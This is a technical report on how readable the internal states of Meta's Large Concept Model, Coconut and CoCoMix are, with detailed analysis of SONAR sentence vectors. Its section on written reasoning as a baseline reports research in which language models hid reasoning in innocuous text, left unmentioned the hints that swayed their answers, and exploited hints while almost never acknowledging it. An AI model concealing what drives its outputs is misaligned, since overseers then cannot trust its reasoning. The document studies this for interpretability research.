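# Reading the intermediate states of Meta's latent language models: the Large Concept Model, Coconut and CoCoMix

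## The three designs and four tests of readability

A latent language model does part of its work in vectors, or lists of numbers, where an ordinary model would write words. Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR, published three of these designs between December 2024 and February 2025: the Large Concept Model, Coconut and CoCoMix. An ordinary model that reasons in text leaves a transcript that anyone can read. When vectors replace part of that transcript, it is unclear what a person can still read and how far to trust it.

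### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of around 100,000 entries. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token and that training has adjusted. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, in a network design known as the transformer, and at every layer the model holds a new list of numbers for every position in the text. Such a list is a hidden state. Near the bottom of the stack it reflects little more than the token itself; higher up it has taken in information from earlier positions. At the top the model multiplies the last hidden state, *h*, by an output matrix, *W*, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. That gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

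probability of each possible next token = softmax(*W h*)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. A hidden state holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the only new input to the next step is that one token.

In a chain of thought, the model uses this loop to reason by writing intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes takes another pass through the whole stack, so a long chain works somewhat like a deeper network. The steps are also prose that a person can check.

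The FAIR teams had different complaints about words, and the complaints shaped what they built.

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models should work at a higher level than words. A researcher preparing a fifteen-minute talk plans a flow of ideas and could express them in other words or another language, but a model that predicts the next token has no explicit level for this kind of planning. The Large Concept Model, released on 12 December 2024, predicts whole sentences. SONAR, an existing Meta encoder and decoder, turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model uses the vectors of the sentences so far to predict the next one, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into text in any of 200 languages. Sentences average perhaps 10 to 20 tokens, so the model handles sequences at least ten times shorter than an ordinary model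 would. The largest version has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the paper presents it as a proof of feasibility.

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, appeared the same month, from FAIR and UC San Diego. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue that most tokens in a chain of thought serve fluency and a few require hard planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each. They also cite brain imaging in which the human language network stays largely inactive during reasoning. While Coconut reasons, it feeds its final-layer hidden state, which they call a "continuous thought", straight back in as the next input instead of converting it to a word. The aim is for the model to reason without language and translate its findings into words only when necessary.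 They tested the idea on a small scale, using GPT-2 (a 2019 model) on school arithmetic and artificial logic puzzles.

CoCoMix, or Continuous Concept Mixing, followed on 13 February 2025. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), four of whom also worked on Coconut, argue that a model needs a great deal of text to learn anything abstract because many tokens are superficial ("the", "a"). They keep ordinary next-token prediction but also train the model to predict concepts. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, many of which people can label. CoCoMix learns to predict which features of a small existing model matter at each point, compresses its predictions into one vector and inserts that vector among its own hidden states. The main goal was to need less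 training text, and at 1.38 billion parameters CoCoMix matched an ordinary model with 21.5% fewer training tokens.

The word "concept" means different things in these papers. Barrault and colleagues define it as an abstract atomic idea, but in practice they treat each sentence as one concept and represent it as a vector. For Tack and colleagues, a concept is a single active feature of the sparse autoencoder, such as one they describe as "site address related", and several apply at every token. They also use "continuous concept" for the compressed vector they insert. This report uses "sentence vector" for Barrault and colleagues' concept and "SAE concept" for the sparse autoencoder feature.

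### Four tests for a readout

A readout is any procedure that turns an internal state into something a person can read. People who call a model "interpretable" tend to conflate four questions about its readouts.

Decodability is whether the state can be put into words at all. This test is easy to pass, because multiplying any hidden state by the output matrix (vocabulary projection) produces a ranked list of tokens, whether or not the state encoded anything like them.

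Fidelity is whether the words match the state. A readout can pass the first test and fail this one. The Large Concept Model may predict a vector unlike that of any real sentence, and SONAR's decoder may still output the nearest plausible sentence. Re-encoding that sentence would give a different vector, which can expose the mismatch. Hidden states inside a transformer have no matching encoder, so researchers usually compare the readout with a gold reasoning trace, the known correct steps for solving the problem. This check is weaker because a mismatch could mean either that the readout is wrong or that the model approached the problem differently.

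A state has causal use if the model depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut models on logic puzzles and then cut the continuous thoughts short, in some runs removing them entirely. The answers almost never changed, so even a perfect transcription of those thoughts would have described something the answers rarely needed.

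Coverage is whether the readout includes everything that shaped the output. Suppose a model's decoded steps are accurate and the model relies on them, but it took those steps because the prompt had leaked an answer. If the readout omits the leak, it passes the test of causal use but fails the test of coverage.

Passing one test does not always depend on passing another. On grade-school arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the same kinds of model did need at least some of their latent steps. They showed this causal use without reading any of the steps. Coverage is the hardest to establish, because nobody has a full list of what went into an answer. Experimenters get around this by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether it appears in the readout.

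### Written reasoning as the baseline

It would be unfair to hold vectors to a standard that prose fails, so the chain of thought should sit the same tests first.

A written chain of thought passes the decodability test automatically because it is already in words. It passes the fidelity test almost automatically too, in the narrow sense that the model receives as its next input the same token the reader sees, so no translation step can go wrong. But the words may not mean the same thing to the model as they do to a reader. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

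The evidence on causal use is mixed. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied widely by task. The small models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to write out their steps did depend on them, needing between 47% and 98% of the written reasoning to reach the answer they would have given with all of it.

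Written reasoning does poorly on coverage. In the standard experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports this experiment with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Oddly, the chains that omitted the hint were the longer ones. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

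Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the spread. The kind of hint mattered a good deal, and so did the way of scoring:

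| Hint in the prompt | Cases | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by keywords plus a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
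| All text hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the professor row. A keyword match counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. The reasoning mentions the professor almost every time, but the judge found that it relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. Young did not check either method against human labels, so we can't tell from the table which is more accurate.

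The percentages for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues got 39%, while Young, with the Sonnet judge, got 74.8% for nominally the same model. He attributes the gap to his blunter hints, possible updates to the hosted model and his looser criterion for acknowledgement. In both studies, a sizeable share of the influenced answers, about one in four for DeepSeek-R1 even on the higher figure, come with reasoning that never acknowledges the hint. Neither figure is a general rate for reasoning models, and the results are specific to the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has long been superseded, and Young's set contains no closed commercial system.

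Which text a person sees also matters. Reasoning models produce a long "thinking" passage and then a short answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 hint-influenced cases by where the hint was mentioned. It appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both passages in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A reader with the full thinking passage would have found some trace of the hint almost nine times in ten, and a reader with only the answer about one time in three. These counts are based on keywords, so they make the models look better than they should, as in the professor row.

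Some researchers object that all this measures the wrong thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, the reasoning produced with a hint passes over options such as glaciers and grasslands, abandons a line of thought that began correctly and arrives at the hinted answer. The reasoning never mentions the hint, but its effect is visible throughout the written steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) regenerates the reasoning from different points to find out whether a hint causes one glaring error or a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence.

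The objection is right about causal use. Reasoning that changes in response to a hint and leads the model to the hinted answer affects that answer, and a count of hint mentions would miss this. The reasoning still falls short on coverage, because a reader can't tell from it what caused the change. The baseline for the three FAIR designs is therefore a readout that anyone can follow and that often affects the answer, but that may omit a planted cause almost never or most of the time, depending on the model, the hint and the scorer. In Young's data alone, the reasoning omits the professor hint in under 3% of cases by the keyword-and-panel count, while Step-3.5-Flash omits the "you gave this answer before" hint in about 86% by the Sonnet judge's scoring.

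### What the three papers claim for themselves

The papers promise very different amounts of readability, and the promises do not track how much of each model a person can actually read.

Tack and colleagues make the strongest claim. They write in their abstract that CoCoMix improves interpretability and steerability, and offers "a transparent way to guide the model's internal reasoning process". The argument is that when a model has to predict SAE concepts, its predictions can be inspected, and turning a concept up or down should change the text accordingly. The evidence is a handful of sample continuations. After the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", amplifying the website-address concept made the model produce a website address. This bears on causal use, since changing the concept changed the output. But the evidence is anecdotal, because a few chosen samples give no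 success rate and cannot show whether the predicted concepts account for most of what the model did.

Hao and colleagues did not design Coconut's continuous thoughts to be readable. They leave the next-token probability undefined while Coconut reasons, because a continuous thought is "not intended to be mapped back to language space". Their objective trains a thought to help predict what comes later, not to summarise the written step it replaces. But they add that the projection onto the vocabulary "can still be calculated for probing purposes". On an arithmetic problem, the tokens they decoded from the first thought matched intermediate results. On logic puzzles, they forced the model to return to words partway through and took the probabilities of its next words as evidence that it was evaluating several paths at once. The paper's best-known claim, that Coconut searches in parallel, rests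 on this readout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping result is in tension with that claim.

Of the three designs, the Large Concept Model is the most likely to be mistaken for interpretable by construction, because it computes in "concepts" and can turn each one back into a sentence. Barrault and colleagues do not claim that a person could follow the network's internal states. They list "Better readability of long-form output by a human" and easier local editing by a user among the design's advantages, but both concern the finished text, and they attribute both to the explicit hierarchy of sentences and words. In their conclusion they warn that small modelling errors could produce vectors that match no valid sentence, which the decoder could not turn into correct text.

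## How the Large Concept Model encodes, predicts and decodes sentences

A segmenter first splits the Large Concept Model's input into sentences. SONAR's encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a transformer predicts the next sentence vector, and SONAR's decoder turns that prediction into text. Barrault and colleagues trained only the transformer and kept SONAR's encoder and decoder fixed. A person can read the model's work only through this decoder, which was trained separately, mostly on translated sentences.

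### Cutting the text into units

Each vector decodes to one stretch of text, so the segmenter determines how much text a person can later read from each vector. Web text is hard to segment because its punctuation is often missing or wrong. Barrault and colleagues compared two tools, SpaCy and Segment any Text. SpaCy uses rules to find where sentences end. Segment any Text is a neural model that estimates the likelihood of a sentence boundary at every token, which helps where punctuation and capital letters are unreliable. They ran both tools over 10,000 documents, or about 500,000 sentences, encoded and decoded every segment with SONAR, and compared the result with the original.

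Both tools did poorly at their default settings, and worst on segments longer than 250 characters. Barrault and colleagues then set a limit of 200 characters and had the tools break longer sentences at the next plausible point. With this limit, Segment any Text did slightly but consistently better than SpaCy, so they used it to prepare the training data.

The model therefore sometimes treats part of a sentence as a whole one. The largest version trained on 2.7 trillion tokens in 142.4 billion vectors, which a commenter on *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, a plain-language summary, calculated as about 19 tokens per vector. Barrault and colleagues suspect that even this unit is too coarse. They write that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, and that splitting the sentence does not necessarily separate them.

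### How SONAR packs a sentence into one vector

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) started from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model for 200 languages. NLLB's encoder has 24 transformer layers and produces a hidden state for every token of the source sentence. Its decoder, also 24 layers deep, writes the translation one token at a time and can use all of those hidden states. SONAR instead averages the encoder's final hidden states into a single vector, so the decoder has only that vector and the tokens it has already written.

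Training then penalises any vector from which the decoder cannot recover the sentence, which makes the vectors decodable. Duquenne and colleagues tried four training objectives, each of which defines recovering a sentence differently.

Under the translation objective, the encoder receives a sentence in one language and the decoder writes it in another. The decoder can't copy the wording, so the vector has to carry the meaning. A sentence and its translation can still have different vectors, because a deep decoder can learn to write the same English sentence from two quite different vectors. The cross-lingual similarity objective therefore penalises the squared distance between the two vectors. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would satisfy this objective perfectly, but the translation objective prevents this because the decoder can't translate different sentences correctly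 from the same vector.

Auto-encoding trains the decoder to reproduce the input sentence, which rewards keeping exact words and details. Denoising is harder because the decoder must recover the original sentence from a damaged input, which it can't do by copying.

Duquenne and colleagues tested combinations on FLORES, a benchmark of the same sentences in 200 languages. They scored text with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a reference. They also ran a search test, in which the English vector nearest to each foreign sentence should be that of its translation, even when the candidates include copies with a changed name, number or causal claim.

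| Training objectives | Round trip in the same language (BLEU) | Translation into English (BLEU) | Errors in the search test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain auto-encoding | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and similarity (weight 0.1) | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| SONAR: translation, similarity (0.1) and denoising (0.01) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |
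| SONAR with a further-trained decoder | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |

The second row shows that a fixed-length vector can hold a sentence almost word for word. But the encoder did this by learning a separate code for each language, and translation into English got much worse. Duquenne and colleagues wanted vectors that mean the same thing in every language, so they gave the copying objective very little weight. As a result, a SONAR vector stores a sentence's meaning better than its wording.

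For the last row, they froze the encoder and trained only the decoder for another 50,000 steps, on vectors drawn at random from between a sentence's vector and its translation's. The round-trip score rose by 9.3 points. Since the encoder's vectors had not changed, some of the information that seemed to be missing was already in them, and the decoder had not learned to use it.

### How well real sentences survive the round trip

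The 41.7 figure is an average over 200 languages, many with little training text, and English does far better. Barrault and colleagues measured round trips on English text with SONAR's own decoder and with a version they trained further on a sample of the Large Concept Model's training data, adding random noise to the vectors so that the decoder would tolerate imperfect ones.

| English text | SONAR's decoder (BLEU) | Further-trained decoder (BLEU) |
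|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Gutenberg books | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 web text | 75.7 | 87.5 |

An example that Duquenne and colleagues print gives an idea of the losses. The original is a 36-word sentence in which a Dr. Ehud Ur, whose posts at a Canadian university and a diabetes association take up most of the sentence, cautions that some research is in its early days. It comes back with "chair" turned into "chairman", "cautioned" into "warned" and "early days" into "early stages". The names, the places and the two posts are intact. (At about 225 characters the sentence is over the Large Concept Model's limit, so that model's segmenter would have cut it.)

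BLEU penalizes each of those substitutions just as it would a wrong number or name, so the score alone can't be used to separate synonyms from errors. Some evidence suggests that synonyms account for a good part of the shortfall. When Duquenne and colleagues used SONAR to transcribe English speech, it scored 69.7 BLEU against 81.3 for Whisper, a dedicated transcription model. On BERTScore, which penalizes paraphrase less, the scores were much closer, at 0.951 for SONAR and 0.972 for Whisper. That test involved a separate speech encoder, so it is only indirect evidence about text.

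The effect of sentence length is less clear. In the segmentation test, sentences of more than 250 characters were reconstructed markedly worse. Elsewhere in the paper, Barrault and colleagues report that the round-trip score drops by only 1–2% for long sentences, and that length does much more damage once a vector contains noise. The 200-character limit may explain some of the difference, since it keeps the longest sentences out of the data.

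Later figures on video captions fit the same pattern. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, encoded and decoded the reference captions of three datasets with SONAR and with its 2026 successor. The short captions scored highest with both versions. VATEX, where a caption is one short sentence, gave round-trip scores of 96 and 99, while the more detailed captions of DREAM-1K gave 70 and 83, and those of PE-Video gave 81 and 89. The lower score in each pair belongs to the successor according to the paper's text, but to the original SONAR according to its chart. The chart is more likely to be right, given how the two versions compare on other tests.

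A high score also doesn't show whether the recovered words came from the vector. Duquenne and colleagues warn that the decoder may instead supply information from its own knowledge of language. A decoder that has seen "Dalhousie University" and "Halifax" together often enough could write "Halifax" after "Dalhousie University" even if the vector didn't encode the city. Encoding and decoding ordinary, predictable sentences can't distinguish the two sources. This matters more for vectors that a model predicted than for sentences a person wrote, because a predicted vector has no original sentence to compare with.

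### What a vector stores

SONAR's vectors preserve word order, although they are made by averaging hidden states, which could easily have lost it. In a small set of informal experiments, the experimenters put one word into a row of identical filler tokens, moved it one place at a time and encoded each version. The vectors traced an arc, in steps that shrank as the word moved further from the start. The decoder returned the word to its proper place in short rows, but beyond about 30 tokens it began to misplace or lose it.

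The experimenters then tried to edit the vectors. They subtracted the vector for one position from the vector for the next, which gave a direction that moved a word one place to the right. The same direction worked for a different word, but only among the same filler tokens. With another filler the arc was different, so no single direction for position seems to hold across sentences.

Word identity was easier to isolate. The experimenters subtracted the vector of a row of words containing "dog" from the vector of the same row with "cat" in its place. Adding the result to the vector of a sentence that contained "dog" twice changed both to "cat". To change only one of them, they had to make the edit specific to a position. They took two rows that both began with "dog" and differed only in the fourth word, and adding the difference between their vectors to the vector of a new sentence changed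 only its fourth word. When they tried to put a noun where a verb belonged, the decoder wrote a different verb instead.

They also encoded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. A sentence and its translation were always closer together than two unrelated sentences, as the similarity objective intends. A small offset, nearly the same for every pair, separated the two languages. Adding it to an English vector produced a vector almost identical to the Spanish one but did not change the decoded text. So the vector records the sentence's original language, which the decoded text doesn't show. This omission is harmless, but it occurs even for a real sentence that decodes perfectly.

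This evidence comes from short texts, many of them artificial, in one pair of languages, and a language model supplied the sentence pairs. It does show that information about words and their order is partly separable inside the vector. Qiu and colleagues found that a vector can also hold information that words leave out. They trained an encoder to map video clips to SONAR vectors, and the Large Concept Model summarised videos better from those vectors than from the vectors of their decoded captions.

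### What changed with Omnilingual SONAR

In June 2026 Meta published *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the encoder and decoder. It keeps the single vector of 1,024 numbers but rebuilds both from Llama 3.2 1B, a small general language model. The researchers first trained them as an ordinary translation system, in which the decoder could use every hidden state of the encoder, and then restricted the decoder to the single vector.

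They also changed how the encoder learns to tell sentences apart. The first SONAR only pulled translations together. The new one adds a contrastive loss, which pulls a sentence towards its translation and pushes it away from other sentences. A later stage of training adds five "hard negatives" per sentence, which are near-copies of the translation with a subtle change. Learning to separate these near-copies should encourage the encoder to store the details that differ.

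The search test suggests that it does, since errors across the FLORES languages fell from 15.3% to 6.1%. Decoding improved too, though Janeiro and colleagues measured it on translation into English, not on same-language round trips. On FLORES, chrF++, a score of overlapping characters and words, rose from 52.9 to 55.4. On Bible text in 1,560 languages, most of which the first SONAR never covered, it rose from 18.7 to 41.3. They write that the new decoder beats translation models and language models up to 30 times its size on every benchmark. This is slightly too strong, because in their own results NLLB-3B has a slightly higher chrF++ on FLORES, at 55.8.

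Qiu and colleagues also describe the old space as reportedly "collapsed", with its vectors crowded together. In support, they report that on one set of captions the new vectors have a total variance of 1.83, against 0.049 for the old ones. But the new vectors are also longer, with a norm of 1.69 against 0.264. Multiplying every old vector by that ratio would raise the variance about 41 times, close to the observed increase of about 37 times. The search test is therefore better evidence than these two figures, which do not show that the new vectors are better separated.

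None of this applies to the published Large Concept Model, which learned to predict the old vectors. Qiu and colleagues had access to both versions but had to align their video encoder with the old version to use the Large Concept Model.

### Predicting the next vector

The Large Concept Model can't give every possible next sentence a probability, as an ordinary language model does with tokens, because there is no list of all possible sentences. Barrault and colleagues tried three alternatives, which differ in what a person can read from them.

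The simplest is regression. A transformer takes in the earlier vectors and outputs 1,024 numbers, and training reduces the squared distance between those numbers and the vector of the sentence that actually came next. The trouble is that a text can usually continue in several ways. Suppose that after some passage the next sentence is *a* half the time and *b* the other half. If the model outputs a vector *v*, its expected loss is

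½ ‖*v* − *a*‖² + ½ ‖*v* − *b*‖²

and the *v* that makes this smallest is (*a* + *b*)/2, the midpoint. If the model committed to *a* it would be exactly right half the time and still have twice the expected loss of the midpoint. With more continuations, the best answer is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. If *a* is the vector for "The room was empty" and *b* for "Her brother was waiting inside", the model's best output is halfway between them, and there may be no sensible sentence there.

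Barrault and colleagues think this probably explains their results. Among the 1.6-billion-parameter models, the regression model came closest to the true next vector on all four test sets but produced the worst text. They used GPT-2 to measure how much more predictable each decoded sentence became given the ten sentences before it. On web text, the regression model scored −0.105, meaning that the context didn't help, while the best diffusion model scored 1.134.

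Diffusion generates a sentence vector by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in about 40 steps. In training, the model receives a real sentence vector mixed with noise, along with the vectors of the preceding text, and learns to recover the clean one. In the version that Barrault and colleagues scaled up, one set of layers processes the preceding vectors once, and a second set does the repeated denoising. Different random starts can lead to different sentences, so the model produces one specific continuation, which largely avoids the averaging problem.

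The softmax of an ordinary language model shows the probability of each alternative token. The diffusion version of the Large Concept Model gives one sentence and no probability, and Barrault and colleagues say they had to devise other metrics because their models don't provide one. To find out what else the model might have written, someone would have to run it many times and compare the outputs.

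The third method replaces each vector with a series of choices from fixed lists. Barrault and colleagues built 64 of these lists, called codebooks, each containing 8,192 vectors. The first choice gives a rough version of the sentence vector, each later choice corrects the remaining error, and the sum of all 64 approximates the original. When they decoded partial sums for real sentences, the round-trip score rose steadily as they added codebooks, reaching about 70% of the unquantised score with all 64. A model that makes its choices in this order has intermediate steps that correspond to rough drafts of a sentence, and one variant also gives a probability for every entry at every step. This makes the method the easiest of the three to read, but its final vector is less accurate.

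The more legible model wrote less coherent text. After further training on stories, the two diffusion models scored 0.968 and 0.938 for coherence on a scale of 0 to 1. The quantised models scored 0.847 and 0.704, the regression model scored 0.482, and a conventional language model of similar size scored 0.984. Barrault and colleagues chose a diffusion version for their 7-billion-parameter model.

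### Which parts a person can read

| Part of the model | What it holds | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of the input sentences | 1,024 numbers each | Yes, usually as a close paraphrase |
| Transformer layers | Hidden states of 2,048 numbers, or 4,096 in the largest model | No |
| Diffusion steps | About 40 successive estimates of the next vector | Not in any tested way |
| Predicted vectors | 1,024 numbers each | Yes, through the decoder |
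| Layers inside SONAR's encoder and decoder | Hidden states for each token | No |

The model's readable states all occur between sentences. The model computes the next sentence in its transformer layers, whose hidden states are in a different space from SONAR's vectors. Only the final layer has a trained map back to SONAR's 1,024 dimensions. Researchers could apply that map to earlier layers, much as they apply vocabulary projection to ordinary language models, but in both cases the output may not accurately reflect what those layers represent.

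The diffusion steps look more promising, because each estimate has the right length for SONAR's decoder. One could decode all 40 to see how a sentence develops. But the early estimates have the same problem as regression. The model makes its first estimate from pure noise, which contains no information about a particular sentence, so its best guess is again roughly the average of all plausible continuations. Decoding the early estimates would therefore mean decoding blends of possible sentences, and the results would not be early drafts of the final one.

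After the Large Concept Model predicts a sentence vector, the transformer takes that vector, not the decoded words, as input for the next step. Barrault and colleagues contrast this with SentenceVAE, an earlier model that has to decode each sentence into text and encode it again before it can continue. Unlike a written chain of thought, the Large Concept Model's decoded text is therefore only a translation of what the model receives, and it is only as faithful as the decoding.

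Barrault and colleagues trained the model only on English, but SONAR let it summarise news in 42 languages. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, it scored 30.4 in Vietnamese and 23.5 in English, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.7.

Barrault and colleagues mark the end of each training document with the sentence "End of text.", which is encoded like any other sentence. Generation stops when a predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the vector for that sentence. It also stops when two predictions in a row are that similar to each other, a sign that the model has begun to repeat itself.

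### What the published tests asked of the model

Barrault and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on summarisation and summary expansion (writing a longer document from a short one), and the smaller models on predicting a document's next sentence and writing stories. In every case the decoded sentences were the model's answer, with no separate stage of reasoning in vectors beforehand, so these experiments don't show whether the decoded vectors would be a trustworthy record of reasoning.

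*Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper* calls the lack of results on standard question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU disappointing. Barrault and colleagues say that long-form generation was the main challenge for their design. They also say that token prediction has an advantage on multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics because its loss trains the model to choose between exact alternatives, and diffusion has no equivalent.

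The model's results on the chosen tasks were mixed. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 36.47 on ROUGE-L, while three instruction-tuned language models of similar size scored between 31.14 and 36.06. On a classifier that estimates whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, its summaries scored 0.767, compared with at least 0.963 for the other models' summaries and 0.850 for human-written ones. Its score on that classifier fell to 0.474 when it expanded summaries from the same source. Barrault and colleagues say the model tends to depart from the original document's wording because its decoder, which was trained on translation, paraphrases.

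Qiu and colleagues later tested the model on image and video tasks, including question answering. Without further training, it got 44.7% on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and a version they trained on images and video got 76.2%. They also scored the model's explanations for questions about pictures, but the task had asked for those explanations.

One experiment came closer to a separate planning stage. Barrault and colleagues trained a model to produce, at each paragraph break, an extra sentence vector describing the next paragraph's topic, and then to write the paragraph with that plan in its context. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the topic descriptions used as training examples, so the plans are ordinary sentence vectors that SONAR can decode. The researchers left the plans out of the text they scored, which makes them the only vectors in the paper that steer the text without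 being part of it. The planning model scored 2.82 out of 5 for coherence and the same model without plans scored 2.74, a small but statistically significant difference. Coherence scores don't measure whether the paragraphs followed their plans.

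## How far the Large Concept Model's decoded sentences can be trusted

SONAR's decoder turns any vector of 1,024 numbers into a sentence, and it has no way to signal that a vector corresponds to no sentence. It was trained on vectors that SONAR's encoder made from real text, or points between two such vectors. The Large Concept Model gives it vectors that a transformer has predicted, and these can lie in parts of the space where the encoder would never put anything. Even then, the decoder picks one likely token after another until the sentence ends.

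Readers can notice and discount some of the resulting failures, such as the ungrammatical sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model's summaries, but a fluent sentence that does not match its vector is harder to catch.

Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, compared several sentence-vector spaces to find one that could help turn brain recordings into text. They estimated that SONAR's vectors effectively vary along only about 197 of their 1,024 dimensions. A prediction error spread evenly over all 1,024 would therefore mostly push a vector away from the region that real sentences occupy.

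The Large Concept Model's diffusion sampler adds a push of its own. At each denoising step the model makes one estimate using the preceding text and another without it, and Barrault and colleagues combine the two:

combined estimate = 3 × (estimate with context) − 2 × (estimate without context)

Classifier-free guidance moves the model's prediction past the estimate made with context, away from the estimate made without it. The technique comes from image generation, where it can overexpose pictures, and Barrault and colleagues borrowed a rescaling step to limit the same effect. Stronger guidance made the decoded text fit its context better, but it also made the predictions more similar to earlier sentences and moved them further from the true next sentence.

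### What noise does to a sentence vector

Barrault and colleagues call a vector fragile if a small change to it can ruin the decoded text. To measure fragility, they encoded 50 million text fragments and rescaled each of the 1,024 numbers by its usual middle value and spread. They then blended in random noise:

noisy vector = √(1 − α) × rescaled vector + √α × random noise

They used nine noise levels, with α from 0.1 to 0.9. Even at α = 0.1, the noise has a weight of about 0.32, against 0.95 for the original vector. They undid the rescaling, decoded each noisy vector and compared the text with the original using BLEU and the similarity that an unrelated encoder assigned to the two texts.

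BLEU fell faster than similarity as the noise increased, so mild noise seems to damage the wording before the general meaning. Noise damages long sentences most. Splitting them helps only partly, because a split in the wrong place can leave pieces that are shorter but more easily damaged.

Individual texts vary widely around the averages. The most fragile 5% were typically links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that switches between languages. Short technical phrases also tended to be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. Barrault and colleagues remark that SONAR reconstructs links, numbers and code "surprisingly well" from exact vectors, so real text can have a good round-trip score and still be fragile. They warn that the factual accuracy of fragile sentences "may easily be compromised" when a model generates them.

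In a much smaller, informal test, SONAR's decoder broke down when the added noise was about half as long as the vector, which leaves a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with the original. This threshold varied considerably with the text.

One response is to make the decoder more tolerant of noise. Barrault and colleagues trained the decoder further on noisy vectors, and its scores then fell markedly more slowly than the original's as noise increased. If prediction errors are meaningless noise, this is a clear gain, because the decoder recovers the sentence whose vector the transformer nearly predicted. But the transformer's next input is still the imperfect vector. A tolerant decoder also turns a wider range of vectors into the same clean sentence, so a reader has less evidence that the vector was wrong.

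Landau and colleagues first reconstructed sentences from exact vectors and scored them with BERTScore. SONAR scored highest at 0.981, ahead of 0.888 for ADA, an OpenAI embedding model, and 0.813 for T5. They then added increasing noise and fitted a curve to the decline in quality. The R² of the fit was 0.902 for SONAR, 0.925 for ADA and 0.333 for T5. This measures how predictably quality falls as noise rises, not how good the reconstructions are, so a space whose text deteriorated quickly but smoothly would also score high.

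One system uses ADA instead of SONAR, partly because sentence length dominates SONAR's space. The correlation between length and the leading directions of variation was 0.819 for SONAR and 0.432 for ADA. Part of the distance between two SONAR vectors therefore reflects the sentences' difference in length.

Their final results also show that plausible text is weak evidence of accurate decoding. Sentences decoded from a listener's brain signals had a BERTScore of 0.830, and a control run with noise in place of the signal reached 0.819. In one example, the listener heard "That will do" and the system produced "Yes! That's cool". The system uses ADA and a different method of turning vectors into text, so these results don't directly measure SONAR's error rate, but they suggest that a BERTScore around 0.8 can be close to what noise alone would get.

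### Distances before and after decoding

For the vectors that the Large Concept Model predicts, Barrault and colleagues used several measures. They gave the model the true preceding sentences of a document, had it predict the next vector, and computed the Euclidean distance from the prediction to the vector of the sentence that really came next. They also decoded the prediction, encoded the resulting text and measured the distance again from there. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in the same batch that lie further from the prediction than the true next sentence does. The results on web text were:

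| Way of predicting | Distance to true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Change | Contrastive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.204 | 0.261 | +0.057 | 69.1% |
| Diffusion, one transformer | 0.279 | 0.273 | −0.006 | 77.1% |
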